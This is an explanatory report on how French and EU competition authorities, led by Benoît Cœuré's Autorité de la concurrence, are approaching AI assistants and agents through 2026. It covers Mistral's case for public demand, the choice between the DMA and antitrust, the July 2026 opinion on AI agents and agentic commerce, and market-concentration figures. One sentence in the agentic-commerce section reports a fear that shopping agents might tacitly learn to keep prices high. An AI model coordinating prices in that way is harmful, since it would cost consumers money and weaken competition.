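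Option Finance also warned companies that they were no longer safe from checks after a deal. The warning probably refers to abuse cases like Doctolib's, because the Live Nation deal suggests that the call-in power was not yet in force.

### Mensch's case for public demand

Mensch wants Europe to have champions but doesn't want to create them through mergers. He told the inquiry that Mistral had turned down offers from buyers and planned to list on the stock market eventually. He also agreed with much of what Cœuré says about Europe. Mistral has had to set up separate legal entities in about ten countries, each with its own employment and tax rules. Venture capital funds own less than 30% of the company, and Mensch said Mistral had turned to American funds because no European ones were available.

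His argument for public purchasing starts with the cost of data centres. He estimated that one gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion a year. The difference pays for research and training new models. Electricity is only about 10% of the cost, so if Europe supplies the power and American companies do the rest, most of the money goes abroad.

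To borrow on that scale, a company needs customers who will commit for years. American companies have more money, so they can build before demand arrives. Mensch feared they would take most of France's spare electricity within two years. He wanted European governments to commit their own spending early and concentrate it on AI, where he thought Europe was strong, instead of spreading subsidies across many digital services.

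Mistral would benefit from this, and its figures are forecasts. Public bodies already provided about 20% of its software revenue, and Mensch said the company was not trying to raise that share by much. He also warned against using regulation to protect European companies, since large American companies can better afford the lawyers and lobbyists.

Cœuré does not seem to have answered Mensch directly. He accepts public purchasing as a tool, and Mensch wants to keep competition within Europe very strong. Both could probably support a preference for European suppliers as long as several could bid. They would be more likely to disagree if governments promised Mistral large orders in advance. In his foreword, Cœuré warns that companies in protected positions innovate less and that the economy then comes to rely on subsidies.

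Mensch's deadline is harder for Cœuré to answer. The EU launched its plan for a single capital market in 2014, and ten years later Cœuré wrote that it had been "sputtering along". In The Capitol Forum's podcast *French Competition Chief Says EU States Undermine Draghi's Agenda* (April 2026), he discussed how member states were still resisting common rules. If Mensch is right about the electricity, American companies will have taken most of it long before Europe has the unified market Cœuré wants.

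## Ex ante regulation, antitrust and AI agents, up to December 2026

In Basel in March 2024, Cœuré asked whether authorities should respond to new problems as they had in the past, and "first try the competition law route", or adapt their regulations upfront. He left the answer to governments and the incoming European Commission. He pointed out that they had more options than in the early 2000s, because the EU now had the DMA, the AI Act (mostly safety rules for AI products) and the Data Act, which among other things makes it easier to change cloud provider.

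Cœuré was firm that regulation secures data portability, users' ability to take their data to another service, better than antitrust does. Antitrust enforcement normally binds one company, and only after the authority has built a case against it. Portability works best if all the large services export data in a form that others can read. For example, someone who has used an AI assistant for two years may not want to explain their job and habits to a new one, and a ruling against one provider doesn't help the customers of the others.

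In a debate five days before Basel, Cœuré had also called for a tool between antitrust and sector regulation. According to the summary on the Autorité de la concurrence's website, he wanted a structural injunction, which would let an authority fix a market that works badly even if no company had abused a dominant position or joined a cartel. Suppose three AI companies all make their assistants work badly with other companies' software. If none is dominant and they have not colluded, antitrust law offers no remedy. Cœuré was speaking about markets in general, and he admitted that long discussions in France and the EU had not yet produced the right concept.

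He also said that in the electricity market, where EDF is dominant, the Autorité preferred to point out the risks early and get safeguards in place, because later penalties or orders might disrupt the market.

The Autorité was more specific in its 2024 opinion, when it asked the Commission to consider using the DMA for "model as a service" platforms, where cloud providers offer ready-trained models. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, offers Anthropic's Claude alongside Amazon's own models, so Amazon both runs the platform and competes on it.

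### One practice under two sets of rules

Antitrust law and the DMA could both apply if Google let its assistant, Gemini, open apps and read the screen on Android phones but denied rival assistants the same access. The authority would have to do different work under each.

In an antitrust case, the authority would have to define the market and show that Google was dominant in it and that the restriction could shut out rivals. Google could reply that it was protecting users' security. A full case takes years. The Commission opened its Google Shopping case in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. Interim measures would be much faster but would not settle the case.

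Under the DMA, the Commission would not have to prove dominance or harm, because it has already designated Android. The regulation requires Google to give other companies' services the same access to the phone's features as its own services get. If it is unclear what this means for AI assistants, the Commission can open a specification procedure and spell out what Google must do, normally within six months. Those requirements apply across the EU and benefit every rival assistant, whereas an order from the Autorité covers only France.

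The DMA is less useful against a company that the Commission hasn't designated. If OpenAI promoted its own shopping service in ChatGPT over competitors' services, the DMA would not apply until the Commission had designated OpenAI as a gatekeeper for ChatGPT. The Commission had not designated any AI service by the summer of 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). In April 2026, the Commission had said that several DMA obligations already applied to some AI technologies, and that it would look closely at whether to designate services such as virtual assistants.

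A dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp was handled under antitrust law. Meta, which has built its own assistant into WhatsApp, introduced terms that excluded competing ones. Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend those terms in December 2025, and the Commission imposed interim measures in June 2026. Antitrust authorities can evidently act before a market has settled, although almost six months passed between the two orders and neither was a final ruling on whether Meta had broken the law.

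### Parallel cases and overlapping laws

In an April 2025 speech to competition lawyers in Paris, Cœuré said that authorities usually impose remedies only in their own territory, so several end up running similar cases against the same company in parallel. He wanted to keep working closely with the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, whose new leaders he had just met in Washington.

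Google's advertising business was Cœuré's main example. A judge in Virginia had ruled twelve days earlier that Google had illegally maintained its dominance in that business, and the Commission had a similar case open. Cœuré said both the Commission and the Justice Department could build on the Autorité's 2021 decision. This kind of cooperation saves work, but the American ruling came almost four years after the French decision.

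Companies sometimes solve the problem themselves, as Meta did when it chose to apply its 2022 advertising commitments beyond France. The DMA also avoids some duplication within the EU because the Commission enforces it for all member states. Cœuré welcomed the first DMA non-compliance decisions against gatekeepers and expected their continuing talks with the Commission to create a culture of compliance.

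In his September 2026 speech at the Cour de cassation, published by the Autorité de la concurrence, Cœuré discussed overlaps between laws. He saw complexity as a possible source of agility, as long as authorities dealt with the contradictions it caused. The press cases against Google and Meta combined competition law with intellectual property law, and the Apple advertising case involved competition and personal data protection.

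He said authorities can no longer apply these laws separately. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority examining an abuse of dominance can find a breach of data protection law if establishing the abuse requires it. The competition authority must first cooperate with the data protection authorities. An AI assistant that draws on users' private messages could easily raise both competition and data protection questions.

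By then, Cœuré's answer to the question he had raised in Basel was to choose the tool case by case. This approach suits the Android and ChatGPT examples, where the better tool depends largely on whether the Commission has already designated the service. But companies would find it harder to know in advance which authority they will face, and the approach leaves open when a problem is serious enough to need a new rule.

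### The inquiry into AI agents

After examining the inputs to generative AI and publishing a study of AI's energy use in December 2025, the Autorité turned to the products that people use. On 8 January 2026, it opened an inquiry into chatbots, which became a broader study of AI agents.

Cœuré appeared before the National Assembly's economic affairs committee on 27 January. The Assembly published a video of the hearing but no written record. On 29 January, the Autorité started a public consultation, which drew about 40 responses. It also heard from Google, OpenAI, the online retailer Cdiscount, the travel site Skyscanner and others before adopting its opinion on 17 July. Cœuré presided over the board and signed the text.

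The Autorité de la concurrence describes an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out tasks with little or no human involvement, for instance by using other software. Its study also covered ordinary assistants, because most products now combine features of agents and assistants. It did not cover the relationship between agents and search engines.

The board found that launching an agent is easier than training a foundation model. A company can pay to use another developer's model, which leaves it more dependent on its supplier, or download one with published weights and run it itself, which requires more technical skill.

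Newcomers find it harder to grow than to get started, mainly because they have to reach users. Microsoft can put Copilot into Office, Google can put Gemini into Android, and Meta can put its assistant into WhatsApp. Many people use several agents, which limits lock-in, but they cannot easily move their data from one to another. Switching may get harder as agents do more. A company that has connected an agent to its email and calendar, corrected the agent's mistakes and taught it the company's preferences would have to repeat much of that work with another supplier.

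Agents are also expensive to run. An agentic task can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) as an ordinary one. The Autorité cited an estimate that an answer cost 4 cents in 2023, whereas a complex task organised by an agent would cost $1.20 on average in 2026. Suppliers have responded by charging business customers by usage instead of a flat fee, and some customers found that their bills could double or triple. The Autorité accepted that suppliers need to cover their costs, but said it could be abusive to attract companies with low prices and then raise those prices once the companies relied on the service.

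### Agents that shop

The Autorité paid particular attention to agentic commerce, in which an agent finds a product, orders it and pays. No such service was available in France in July 2026. Agents could recommend products but sent customers to the shop's website to buy them. They accounted for less than 5% of visits to French shopping sites, although the Autorité thought the share might reach almost 25% by 2030.

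To see how ChatGPT and Gemini make recommendations, the Autorité's staff asked them 350 shopping questions and 200 follow-up questions and recorded the sources they cited. The questions covered electronics, household appliances, accommodation and transport. The Autorité published its code and data, and cautioned that the results had no statistical significance.

A search engine shows a page of links, but an agent may offer only one or a few products. The agent's developer therefore has considerable power over which shops get customers, and may be tempted to favour its own services or those of paying partners. Repeat purchases could make this worse. If an agent reorders the same washing powder every month without comparing prices, any bias in the first recommendation affects each later order, and a cheaper rival may never get a chance.

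Agents also need common technical standards to read shops' catalogues and place orders. Google and OpenAI have each helped develop one. Open standards would spare small shops from building a separate connection for every agent, but most respondents worried that a dominant company might take control of a standard and set the terms for everyone else.

Some companies also feared that agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude. The Autorité considered this unlikely for now, because agents cannot yet negotiate or buy independently.

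### What the 84% measures

The figure that Clubic reported, more than 84% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined, comes from the data firm Sensor Tower. The Autorité de la concurrence took it from an article on the French news site 01net. It is a worldwide figure for May 2026, not a French market share, and the Autorité did not specify whether it measures users, visits or revenue. Sensor Tower is best known for tracking the use of apps and websites, so the figure probably measures use. If so, it could understate the share of companies that sell mainly to businesses.

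The French opinion calls this a share of the "sector", while the English summary in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) refers to the "global market". In competition law, a market is a group of products that customers treat as substitutes, and the 84% figure doesn't show that agents form one. The figure also combines the shares of three competing companies, so it can't show that any of them is dominant.

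Cœuré's 2024 prediction was right about concentration but has so far been mostly wrong about who would benefit. Of the four incumbents he named, only Google is among the three leaders. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta share the remaining 16% or less with Mistral, Perplexity, xAI and all others. But OpenAI still rents computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and its competitor Google.

### Existing law first

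Most respondents wanted a stable legal framework, and only a few asked for rules specific to AI agents. Many of them would have to follow any new rules, so their preference is not surprising. But the Autorité de la concurrence agreed that new laws take too long for such a fast-moving sector, and noted that the AI Act was not yet fully in force. It recommended making full use of existing law. If more was needed, it said, authorities should start with guidelines or with consultations similar to the DMA's specification procedure, and any new law should preferably come from the EU.

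The Autorité also asked competition authorities to watch large companies' investments in and partnerships with rival agent developers, users' freedom to replace a default agent, and the criteria agents use to rank or recommend services.

In June 2026, the Commission provisionally concluded that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the DMA. The Autorité welcomed this and repeated its 2024 request that the Commission consider designating model platforms as well. It also wanted the Commission, if it designated them, to make sure that developers could access the platforms and appear on them on fair terms.

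The Autorité's recommendation on portability was surprisingly soft given what Cœuré had said in Basel. It invited companies to let users change agents without losing much information or functionality, and to make their services work with competitors' agents, but it did not ask for a new legal obligation. Companies with many users have little reason to make leaving easier, so they may well ignore the invitation. The Autorité also called for open standards in agentic commerce, and for public bodies to teach people, especially the young, how agents work.

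### Too early or too late

The International Center for Law & Economics, the US think tank that doubted the Autorité's theory about data, argues that companies enter AI markets so quickly that lasting market power is hard to predict. The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic supports this, as does the 01net headline reporting that ChatGPT had lost its majority for the first time. An authority that had written rules around ChatGPT's lead a year earlier might have chosen the wrong target.

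The Autorité's distinction between entry and growth is a partial reply. Google said that Gemini's monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million in the year to May 2026, as one would expect if building an assistant into popular products gave it a large advantage. Better models may also explain some of the growth. Either way, ChatGPT was losing ground to Google, one of the incumbents Cœuré had warned about.

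In July 2026, the National Assembly's inquiry into digital dependence found competition law too slow, the opposite of the think tank's conclusion. The inquiry had heard Mistral's Arthur Mensch in May. The Autorité's head of investigations, rather than Cœuré, had appeared before it on 5 May.

The Autorité de la concurrence also answers this criticism in its opinion, citing the WhatsApp orders as proof that authorities can act fairly quickly and get results. That is convincing where a company has taken a clear step that an authority can suspend, such as changing its terms, but less so where the harm builds up gradually, as when customers keep customising their agents until leaving becomes too much trouble. Rules set in advance would help most in such cases, because there may be no single act to stop.

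Legislation is also slow. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, but gatekeepers did not have to comply until March 2024. ChatGPT came out in between. This delay supports the Autorité's preference for adapting the DMA over writing a new law, but only if the Commission uses the powers it already has.

### 4 December 2026

The Autorité de la concurrence says it co-hosted the G7 summit on AI inputs in Paris on 4 December 2026 with the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control.

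The Élysée published its plan to reappoint Cœuré on the same day. The relevant committee in each house of parliament must first give its view under Article 13 of the French constitution. Together, the committees can block the appointment if at least three-fifths of the votes cast are against it. Cœuré's current term ends in January 2027.
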